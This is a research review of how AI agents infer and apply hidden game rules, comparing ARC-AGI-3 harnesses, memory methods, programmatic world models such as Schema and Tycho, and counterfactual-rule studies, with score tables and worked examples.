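The July comparisons may not have been made under equal conditions. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Claude's interface already offered. François Chollet replied for ARC Prize that it allows general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, but accepts it as long as developers clearly report the settings and the cost.

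ARC Prize has since decided to report both results, but others can still cite only one. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%.

The Provider Adapter is the better test of whether a model can infer rules, because it preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and the people who set the human baseline also remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. The Standard harness also requires the model to write notes good enough to resume from, so a model can score badly there if it finds the right rule but fails to record it. However, researchers can read those notes but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it is harder to tell what a model had learned from a successful run with the Provider Adapter.

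### Learn2Play Bench

ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests memory within a game. Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, tests what agents carry from one attempt to the next. Its 20 text games involve no chance, and they give the agent a goal and a list of available actions but not the rules. In Poisoner, for example, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts and rejects.

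Ten of the games are identical in every episode. The other ten change the characters, objects or layout each time but keep the underlying rules, so the player can't succeed by repeating the same actions. Agents play most games for five episodes, but five harder games last ten and count three times as much in the overall averages. Each agent plays every game in three trials and starts each trial with no memory of the others.

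To compare games, Li and colleagues divide each score by a reference score and multiply by 100. The reference is an established maximum in 14 games and an estimate or partial result in the other six. They then calculate four measures:

- Max is the highest score in a trial, averaged over the three trials. Peaks of 40, 60 and 80 give a Max of 60.
- Mean is the average score over all episodes.
- Learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few.
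- Learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, in points per episode.

For learning gain over $T$ episodes, with $y_t$ as the average score in episode $t$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{LG} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right), \qquad k = \min\left(3, \lfloor T/2 \rfloor\right)$$

An agent that scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 in five episodes has a Mean of 46. With $k = 2$, the gain is the average of the last two scores (65) minus the average of the first two (25), or 40 points. The slope is 13 points per episode.

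Li and colleagues tested eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source programming harness that keeps the earlier episodes of a trial available to the model. They also ran two of these models in the model developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
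| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
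| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

The harness again made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's Max was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, a larger gap than between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Small differences between models are less reliable because each model had only three trials. The standard deviation of Max across trials was 2.7 points for Opus 5.5 and 5.5 for GPT-6 Astra, so the 3.9-point difference between them could be due to chance.

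Li and colleagues' conclusion that top human players outperform the best agents holds only for the peak score of the single best player in each game. Opus 5.5 had a higher Mean than those players, 61.0 against 53.5, and a higher peak than the best three players. No individual achieved the human peak of 84.3, which combines different people's best results across the games. Picking the best of more than 20 people also favours the humans, because the models' figures are averages over all their trials. The average participant had a lower Max than every model except GPT-5 mini.

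People may still explore differently from agents. Li and colleagues compared consecutive episodes in the games that never change, using a measure that is 1 when two sequences of actions are identical. The average was 0.54 for the best three people and 0.66 for the agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and agents 22%. However, the agents all ran Opus 5 with one of six kinds of memory, and one kind kept nothing between episodes. An agent that starts from scratch each time is likely to repeat itself, so some of the difference may come from missing memory rather than a weaker tendency to explore.

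In Model Auditor, a game where the player probes a machine and then predicts its outputs, people explored less. Over five episodes, one of the two best people used 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 probes, and the other used 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. Opus 5 wrote programs to fit the machine's rules and to check whether any other rules fitted as well, which the people were not allowed to do.

### Complete records and summaries

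Li and colleagues compared the six kinds of memory while keeping the model the same:

- With no carry-over, the agent forgets everything at the end of an episode.
- With complete histories, the prompt contains the full record of earlier episodes, and the harness drops the oldest only when space runs out.
- Reflexion adds short lessons that the model writes after each episode.
- EvoTest rewrites the agent's guiding prompt, along with a small program that extracts the state of the game.
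- ReasoningBank turns each success or failure into a few reusable lessons.
- Agent Workflow Memory stores multi-step plans from successful episodes and ignores failed ones.

| Memory | Kimi K3: Max | Mean | Gain | Slope | Opus 5: Max | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 4.69 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 2.87 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | 1.8 | 1.01 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 9.4 | 2.52 |
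| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 3.35 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 | 2.93 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | 8.3 | 2.59 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 12.3 | 2.85 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | 4.8 | 0.62 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| No carry-over | 54.7 | 31.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |

Without carry-over, neither model improved meaningfully from early to late episodes. If a researcher tested them only in this condition, they would look incapable of learning, even though they learned well when their records were available. Agent Workflow Memory did little better, perhaps because it discards failures. In Poisoner, a dish the king rejects can reveal as much about his tastes as one he accepts.

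With Kimi K3, complete histories came first on every measure, though they tied with EvoTest on Mean. With Opus 5, other methods led on every measure. EvoTest had the best Max and Mean, ReasoningBank had the best gain, and Reflexion had the best slope, although the differences in gain and slope were much smaller than the variation between trials. With GPT-5 mini, complete histories led only on Mean. Averaged over the three models, they led on everything except Max. Keeping the whole record is therefore a good default, but a capable model can sometimes do better with a summary.

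Keeping the complete history is also expensive, because the harness resends it with every action. With Opus 5, this cost an estimated $3.09 per episode, compared with $1.17 for EvoTest and $0.79 for Reflexion.

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 reached a higher Max in OpenCode than with any of the six methods. OpenCode lets the model decide when to look back at earlier feedback, run calculations or check a plan, so better use of memory may explain only part of the gain. GPT-5 mini, the weakest model, reached a Max of 34.0 in OpenCode, below the 48.7 it reached with no carry-over.

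### Remembering what worked without knowing why

An agent can keep an accurate record and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one trial of Poisoner, GPT-5 mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five episodes. It recorded this as a policy in its notes, although the menu changed and the king had rejected some first dishes. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted in two episodes and concluded that sourness did not matter. It then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness.

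To measure how well knowledge transfers, Li and colleagues compared each of the ten changing games with a version they kept the same for ten episodes. Claude Sonnet 5's learning slope was 4.90 points per episode when the game stayed the same and 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In a test of only the unchanging versions, Sonnet 5 would have looked like the faster learner.

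In earlier episodes of an office game called SynergyCorp, Opus 5 learned which items on a boss's desk predict what that boss responds to. In a later episode, it used this knowledge on bosses it had never met and scored 137, the maximum. In the same episode, Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67, because the tests used up its limited actions.

### How a summary can lock in a false rule

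A summary can also add a rule that the evidence doesn't support. In Gemforge, players combine ingredients into gems and then fuse gems into more valuable ones. One Opus 5 agent using EvoTest tried a single fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. By the fifth episode, its guiding prompt included a rule never to fuse gems of the second or third tier. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791.

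The failure showed only that jade and opal do not fuse. If a tier had six kinds of gem, there would be 15 possible pairs, and one failure would leave 14 untested. The prompt ruled out all of them, including at least one that works. Trying another pair would have exposed the mistake, but the rule forbade it. The agent's later records therefore contained no evidence against the rule, and its steady score of 83 gave no sign of a problem.

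With the complete history in its prompt, the agent could have noticed that it had tried only one fusion. But having a complete history does not guarantee that the model will check it. Another Opus 5 agent, playing in OpenCode with its earlier episodes available, saw a fusion fail and wrote "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as finished and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. Li and colleagues therefore do not claim that the EvoTest case explains the overall difference between summaries and complete histories.

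They suggest storing each rule with a link to the observations behind it. In Gemforge, the entry might read "fusion fails (one test, jade with opal)". An agent that read this before its next episode would have the rule in a short form and could see that it rested on a single test.

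## Stating the rule as text or as a program and testing it

Karten's *Continual Harness* grades the evidence for every entry in an agent's memory, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly. But the agent still has to read the written rule and judge whether a new observation contradicts it. If the agent writes the rule as a program instead, a computer can run the program on every past action and compare the output with what happened.

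Such code is a programmatic world model. The agent can also run it to predict where a series of actions would lead before taking any of them in the game.

### From coloured cells to a tested program

Suppose an agent plays a game made of coloured cells and has pressed the right-arrow key five times. The first four presses moved a blue cell from column 1 to column 5, one column at a time. On the fifth press it stayed in column 5, next to a grey cell in column 6.

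The agent begins by deciding what the objects are. It treats the blue cell as a piece at column `x` and row `y`, and the grey cells as walls. Then it writes a rule for the key. Here are two candidates, each of which returns the piece's next column:

```python
def stop_at_wall(x, y, grid):
    return x if grid[y][x + 1] == GREY else x + 1

def stop_at_five(x, y, grid):
    return min(x + 1, 5)
```

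The next step is replay. The harness gives a program $P$ each recorded observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, and collects the steps at which the prediction differs from the next observation:

$$\mathcal{M}(P) = \{\, i : P(o_i, a_i) \neq o_{i+1} \,\}$$

Both programs reproduce all five presses, so neither has any mismatches. Level 2 then begins with the piece in column 5 and an empty cell to its right. The agent presses the key, and the piece moves to column 6. `stop_at_wall` predicted this, but `stop_at_five` predicted column 5. `stop_at_wall` now matches all six transitions, and `stop_at_five` matches five.

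When a program fails, the agent revises it and replays the whole record, because a repair can break something that used to work. Once the program fits the record, the agent simplifies it and uses it to plan, trying sequences of actions inside the program until one reaches the goal.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows these steps in an ARC-AGI-3 game. The agent's program predicted that a key-shaped object would stay orange, but the object turned blue. On replay, the program predicted 138 of 139 transitions correctly. After the agent added the missing colour change, the program predicted all 139, and a search through 795 distinct states found a 15-step route to the goal. The harness carries out such a route one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

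In another game, Zeng and colleagues removed the replay tool. The agent then revised its program in a way that improved predictions on the current level but reduced the program's agreement with the full record from 97.7% to 65.2%.

### What a preference for shorter programs adds

The agent could patch `stop_at_five` with an exception, so that it stops at column 5 on level 1 and at column 9 on level 2. That program fits all six transitions, so it gets a full score on replay. A table that lists the six positions and their results also gets a full score, although it predicts nothing about a seventh position.

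A preference for simplicity separates them. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best program minimises

$$L(P) + L(D \mid P)$$

where $L(P)$ is the length of the program and $L(D \mid P)$ is the length of whatever else one needs to reproduce the observations $D$. If a program already reproduces everything, the second term is zero and the shortest program wins. The table needs a new entry for every new position, and the patched program needs a new number for every level. `stop_at_wall` stays the same length however long the game goes on.

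After five transitions, though, the shorter of the two programs was the wrong one. A preference for short programs is a form of prior knowledge, and it can mislead an agent until an informative action shows which program is right. A program's length also depends on the concepts the agent already has. `stop_at_wall` is short only because the agent had already decided that grey cells are walls and the blue cell is a piece. Without those concepts, a program would have to describe the same rule as changes to thousands of separate cells.

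### What replay cannot prove

Replay shows only that a program's predictions match past observations. `stop_at_wall` has passed every test so far, but nobody knows whether it correctly predicts what happens when a piece meets a door or another piece.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a case from a maze game with moving patrols. The agent's program fit all earlier evidence and predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's cell because the patrol would move away. The player did enter safely, but the patrol exploded. The program had correctly predicted the important part, that the player would be safe, but for the wrong reason, and only the picture of the explosion revealed the mistake. With the corrected rule, the program matched all 168 recorded transitions, and a search found a 12-action route that finished the level.

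Planning can expose an error that replay misses. In another game, the agent assumed that every piston extends downward, as all the earlier ones had. It searched all 6,888 states that its program could reach and found no way to win. Since the designers had made the level winnable, some rule had to be wrong. The agent then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface that holds it, confirmed this in play, and finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

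Replay also gives no evidence about a goal that the agent has never reached. In a game with a gripper and coloured blocks, Tycho's program repeatedly reproduced the observed transitions exactly. The agent guessed one target arrangement after another from a picture on the screen, planned a route to each and carried it out. The accurate program made these wrong targets easier to reach, and the agent spent 314 actions on them without completing a level.

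### Choosing the objects

Systems that learn a game as a set of explicit rules predate ARC-AGI-3. EMPA (Tsividis et al., 2021) learns a theory of what kinds of objects exist, what happens when they collide and what ends the game, and uses it to explore and plan. In WorldCoder (2024), a language model writes the transition and reward rules in Python and revises them to fit experience. PoE-World (2025) combines many small programs into a model that assigns probabilities to outcomes, so it can represent random events.

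Zeng and colleagues point out that such methods typically start from a ready-made description of the state. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent gets only coloured cells and has to find the objects itself. Two systems from July 2026 take different approaches to this problem.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, have the agent sort what it sees into types of object, and then count what each action does to each type. For a group of $n$ observations that share an object type, an action and a context, with $m$ possible effects, the estimated probability of effect $e$ is

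$$\hat{q}(e) = \frac{1 + C(e)}{m + n}$$

where $C(e)$ is how often the effect occurred. The system then measures how uncertain the effect is:

$$\eta = \frac{H(\hat{q})}{\log m}$$

$H$ is the entropy, so $\eta$ is 1 when all effects look equally likely and approaches 0 as one becomes certain.

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, clicking a square changes its colour, and on later levels some clicks also change nearby squares. Suppose ten clicks have changed five squares alone and five squares together with their neighbours. Each effect then has an estimated probability of 6/12, and $\eta$ is 1. The game involves no chance, so mixed results mean that the agent has grouped squares that differ. If the squares that change their neighbours all carry a mark, the agent can split the group by that mark. The five clicks in each new group have the same effect, and $\eta$ falls to 0.59. It stays above zero because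 five clicks are few, so the system may suggest more clicks.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public games and completed 20 of them. Without the counts, it scored 58.2% and completed 12, and it tended to repeat familiar actions and leave unexplained ones untested.

OPINE-World also keeps plain-language notes beside the code for ideas too vague to program. In tests on one game, the agent needed fewer actions and tokens early on when it had these notes. Courtis and colleagues also found that code should not necessarily be divided by object type, even when an agent thinks in terms of objects. Programs predicted unseen transitions worst when every rule had to belong to one type of object, because a collision between two objects doesn't belong to either one.

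Tycho leaves the choice of objects entirely to the agent. Its programs must supply four functions, which build the starting state, apply an action, draw the resulting picture, and recognise winning and losing. For a painting game, the agent chose a state containing the canvas, the brushes and the selected colour. For the maze with patrols, it reduced the 64 by 64 picture to a map of 9 by 13 rooms. The drawing function may leave cells blank if the agent doesn't know what they will show, such as those in a bar that counts down the remaining moves.

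With Opus 4.8, Tycho's best version scored 88.5%, ten points more than OPINE-World. But Tycho ran the model at a higher reasoning effort and under different limits on play, so the gap doesn't show that free choice is better.

### Rodionov's comparison of text and programs

None of these scores shows how much the program itself contributes. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had built an agent that combined a program, replay, planning and repeated requests to simplify. It scored 58.1% on the public games with GPT-5.5 in May. Rodionov then took the combination apart in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which compares four versions of a simpler agent:

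- The text version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The executable version must also maintain a program and planning code, in any form it likes.
- The simplified version adds regular prompts to drop distinctions that the evidence doesn't force and to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verified version adds a fixed layout for the program, ready-made checking tools, and an instruction to reproduce the recorded frames exactly.

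The checking tool starts from the first frame of each recorded attempt, runs the recorded actions, and requires all 4,096 cells of each settled frame to match. A second tool checks that the planner can win completed levels inside the program.

All four versions run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and can execute Python. The text version can therefore write a quick script, but it doesn't have to maintain a simulator. Each version played each of the 25 public games once, with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the scores, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in brackets.

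| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% (85) | 33.5% (92) | 30.6% (88) | 39.2% (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% (71) | 44.7% (73) | 53.1% (59) | 53.7% (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% (36) | 51.2% (53) | 58.4% (34) | 65.6% (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% (17) | 69.7% (17) | 73.1% (14) | 74.8% (12) |

The verified version scored highest every time. With GPT-5.5, plain text beat the unverified program at both effort levels, by 7.7 and 2.8 points. Writing a simulator takes effort away from playing, and without systematic checks the simulator may be wrong. Simplification helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one. Rodionov had expected that refactoring might damage a model the agent had not yet got right.

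Changing the model or its effort often affected the score more than changing the version did. Averaged over the four versions, the score ranged from 34.4% in the weakest setting to 72.5% in the strongest.

Rodionov measured cost in tokens weighted by price, and the verified version cost 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the text version. The result can't be attributed to replay alone, because the verified version also received the fixed layout and the templates.

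Each game was run only once, so luck can decide which version scores higher when the results are close. In one game, the verified version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.8%, although it scored between 48% and 100% on the same game in the other three settings. A perfect score there would have raised its average by 3.8 points, more than its lead over the text version in that setting.

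Rodionov then ran the text and verified versions, both with some updates, on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Version and effort | Score | Unsolved levels | Total actions | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 92.3% | 5 | – | 32 million |
| Verified, extra high | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 million |
| Text, maximum | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 million |
| Verified, maximum | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 million |

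The human baselines for the same levels add up to 17,135 actions. At maximum effort, the text version therefore completed all the levels with 41% fewer actions in total than people. It still scored below 100% because credit for each level is capped, so fast levels could not fully make up for slow ones.

Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games and may have been trained on them. According to Zeng and colleagues, the model's training data end in February 2026, a month before the games' release. This makes such exposure less likely, except for any game that had already appeared in the 2025 preview.

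### Schema's scores near 99%

Schema, the harness that found the colour change, also has the agent write a program, and adds a search tool and a check on every action. In July its developers announced a score of about 99% on the public set. Lehmann and colleagues explain that the developers played every game with Opus 4.8, used the stronger Fable 5 to replay those that scored below 80, and kept the better result for each game.

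Replaying low-scoring games with a second model and keeping the better result raises the reported average even if the second model is no better than the first. Suppose an agent scores 100 on half of its runs and 60 on the other half, for an average of 80. If it replays every game on which it scored 60 and keeps the better result, half of the replays score 100, and the reported average rises to 90.

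The September paper's separate results for each model show that the high scores do not depend on mixing models. Fable 5 scored 99.2% in Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding harness. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 96.7% in Schema and 62.3% in Codex, and Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% in Schema and 45.4% in Claude Code.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from programs. Rodionov's text version also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at maximum effort on the same games and scored 96.0%, almost the same as Schema. The two Codex results differ by 34 points, although neither required a program. Rodionov's text version was prompted to maintain a description of the game and analyse each failed attempt. A bare coding harness lacks these prompts, which may account for much of the difference. The two studies may also have used different software versions and limits.

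Zeng and colleagues removed one part of Schema at a time and tested each version with Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replay | 62.3% |
| Without the search tool | 59.2% |
| With prose in place of the program | 58.8% |
| Without checks while acting | 52.4% |

The program clearly helped in one level, where the agent had to fit pieces together while one of them grew. The agent listed the possible arrangements and needed 279 actions with a program, compared with 1,219 with prose, when it went back and forth over the connection rules.

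But the version that had a program and did not check its predictions while acting scored lower than the prose version. It often continued a plan after a prediction had failed, and 58% of its actions came after such a failure. This agrees with Rodionov's finding that GPT-5.5 can do worse with a program that is not checked against the game than with no program.

### A more accurate program can go with a lower score

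If checking helps, a more accurate program might lead to better play. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with four versions of Tycho, all using Opus 4.8. One had no program, and in another the playing agent wrote the program. In the other two, a separate builder agent maintained it, either when the player asked or automatically after every failed check.

| Who maintains the program | Score | Transitions predicted correctly | Estimated cost |
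|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1% | – | $5,660 |
| The player | 85.4% | 13.9% | $7,270 |
| A builder, on request | 88.5% | 16.2% | $5,780 |
| A builder, automatically | 83.1% | 88.1% | $8,030 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs, but the player scored lower than when it decided when to call the builder itself. A single wrong cell fails a transition, so much of the repair work may have gone into details that don't affect play. With automatic repair, the player also had no working program before almost half of its actions.

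The ranking of the three versions with a program is uncertain. Only one lead, that of the builder on request over no program, is larger than expected from the particular mix of games. The table does show that replay accuracy is a poor predictor of the score.

The same builder-on-request design scored 100% on the public games with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 result is weaker evidence of rule inference because that model's training data run to May 2026, two months after the games' release.

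### GPT-6 Astra's notation and tools

In these systems, the agent is told to write a program or at least given the means to do so. GPT-6 Astra developed something similar on its own in ARC Prize's tests, where it wrote its notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms that it identified by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded which screen position to click for each operation, or the turn number and the player's position, load and direction.

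ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as an algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language. A computer can't run the shorthand, so nothing checks it automatically. But like a program, it names the objects and gives their state exactly, which leaves little room for a vague rule. Other models write similar notes, though ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, the searchable-record harness by Alexis Fox and co-authors. Astra could run programs there, and it wrote a set of tools for each game. In the maze with patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what it observed. Astra arrived at much the same cycle as Schema, writing a model, testing it and extending it, without being given that cycle.

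### Whether stronger models still need the program

The strongest models can solve ARC-AGI-3 without maintaining a program of the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with a text description. Astra scored 99.9% on the Semi-Private games using the Provider Adapter, which, according to ARC Prize, gives the model no place to run code. NVIDIA chose not to build its AVO agent around a programmatic world model, and the agent also completed every public level.

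One model can also use rules that another has written in plain text. Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, the weaker model, scored 96.4% on the public games after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Gemini did not have to discover the rules, so its score shows only that written rules can be good enough to act on.

Strong models nevertheless write code when they can. Strands Agents ran Opus 5 in a general-purpose harness, where it scored 99.95% and wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, about 29 per game. These models no longer seem to need the instruction to maintain one complete simulator, and instead choose when to write code for a calculation.

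With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, Rodionov's verified version led text by only 2.8 points, but text had already reached 96.0%, so no method could have led by more than about 4. The shrinking lead therefore does not establish a trend. A test that strong models nearly solve can't show whether programs would help them on harder tasks.

Zeng and colleagues tried Astra on two such tests. One, DiG-bench, consists of text games with hidden rules and few lives. At medium effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. More reasoning therefore replaced most of the program's benefit, much as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

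MazeBench is a world of 256 connected rooms that takes tens of thousands of actions to explore. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 in Codex, at a similar cost. Schema's program had grown to about 2,000 lines, while a version with prose had about 6,100 lines of notes. Early on, the agent had learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted the conversation at least 20 times, the agent used that rule to plan a 38-action route through a new ice maze, and all its predictions were correct. The comparison covers only a few runs, but it suggests that programs remain useful when the record is too long to fit in a model's context.

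Researchers can also read an agent's program to find out which part of the rule it got wrong. When Tycho failed the gripper game, its code showed that it had the movements right but the goal wrong.

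## Acting on a rule that contradicts prior knowledge

An agent can also know the correct rule and still not follow it. In the Mars environment, GPT-4 wrote that a table requires two diamonds, then planned to gather wood to make one. A low score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to find the rule or failed to follow it. Researchers can separate the two by telling the agent the altered rule, checking that it understands, and comparing its performance with the ordinary version of the same task. When Tang and colleagues told one agent the rules of an altered Mars world, most but not all of the gap in its score closed.

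### Addition in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed 11 tasks for this kind of comparison. They treat a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the question and $w$ is the set of conditions under which to answer it. Most tests vary only $x$, but theirs also change $w$ from the usual conditions to less common ones, which makes a counterfactual task.

In one task, the model adds two-digit numbers in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. To add 25 and 36, it starts with 5 + 6, which is eleven, or one nine and two units. It writes 2 and carries 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 is 6, so the answer is 62. A model that reverts to base ten answers 61.

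The comprehension check uses an easier question about the same rule, such as which number follows 18. The answer is 20 in base nine and 19 in base ten. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with a prompt to think step by step.

| Base | Sums correct | Comprehension check | Sums correct after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
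| 11 | 56.5% | 91.0% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 100% | 88.7% |

Misunderstanding the instruction explains little of GPT-4's drop in accuracy in base nine. It got 38.6% of the sums right, but would have got about 88% right if it had understood the instruction 90% of the time and then added as well as it did in base ten.

The gap was also large in chess. When the researchers swapped the knights and bishops at the start of the game, GPT-4 could always name the pieces' new positions. But its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

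The comparison depends on the two versions being equally hard, which Wu and colleagues admit they cannot guarantee. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average. A model may also work indirectly. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes how this would work in base eight, with the model converting the numbers to base ten, adding them, and converting the result back. Each extra step can introduce an error. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar workaround for melodies in an unusual key, but respond that a model that needs it may have learned the task only in its usual form.

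GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern across bases. Worked examples more than doubled its accuracy in base 9, so it could apply the rule much more often than its result without them suggested.

### Newer models and altered tables

Models have changed greatly since GPT-4, and a more recent test suggests that the gap now depends on how much reasoning a question requires. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changes the facts in a database but keeps each question's wording and the steps needed to answer it, which controls difficulty better than changing the number base does.

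When the answer was in a single table cell, GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate with true and altered facts. On questions that required combining tables or longer reasoning, it was less accurate with altered facts, by 10.1 points at the middle level of difficulty and 18.9 points at the hardest. For example, if a table places Paris in Italy, a model may correctly copy "Italy" when asked where Paris is, but leave Paris out when adding up the populations of Italian cities.

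Stronger models followed the altered tables better, though a gap remained. These questions differ too much from the 2023 tasks to show how much models have improved at, for example, base-nine arithmetic.

### Training on one version of a rule

Training can make a model better or worse at following a changed rule. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a card game. The player must combine the values of four cards, using each exactly once, to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated these values.

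Under the training rule, a player with a jack, 7, 4 and 3 can reach 24 by adding the cards (10 + 7 + 4 + 3). Under the test rule, the jack counts as 11, so the same sum gives 25 and the player needs a new solution, such as (11 − 7 + 4) × 3.

The researchers started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with some supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They then trained it further with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct results, with the same amount of computation for each. They also trained models to navigate city streets with compass directions and tested them with "left" and "right". The table gives the share of card games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rule.

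| Task | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More supervised fine-tuning made the models worse under the changed rule in all four tests, while reinforcement learning made them better. But the model trained by reinforcement learning still failed 85% of the text card games with the new card values.

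Chu and colleagues also found that the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. Reinforcement learning improved the result under the changed rule by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten.

The title's contrast is too simple even for these experiments. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no useful reward. It also failed after too much supervised fine-tuning, and the model kept returning to the training rule.

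The training data may have contributed as much as the method to the poor generalisation. Every training prompt gave the same card values, so a model could fit the data without using that line, much as the CoinRun agent could succeed without using the coin's position until the coin was moved in some training levels. A comparable experiment would vary the card values during supervised fine-tuning so that the model had to use them. Without that experiment, the results show that supervised fine-tuning on one rule generalised badly, but not that supervised fine-tuning necessarily does so.

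### Inferring a rule and carrying it out

The agents in these experiments knew the rule from the prompt. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), agents instead infer a rule from demonstrations and then act on it in a text adventure. The agent must buy a weapon at an armory, travel to a guardian and defeat it. The guardian's class and role determine which weapon works.

In one version, an enemy's class determines the size of the weapon needed to defeat it, and its role determines the colour. Rangers require a colossal weapon and captains a standard one, while prophets require a crimson weapon and berserkers a grey one. The demonstrations might show how to defeat a ranger-prophet, a captain-prophet and a captain-berserker, but not a ranger-berserker. An agent that has inferred the rule buys a colossal grey weapon for the ranger-berserker on its first try.

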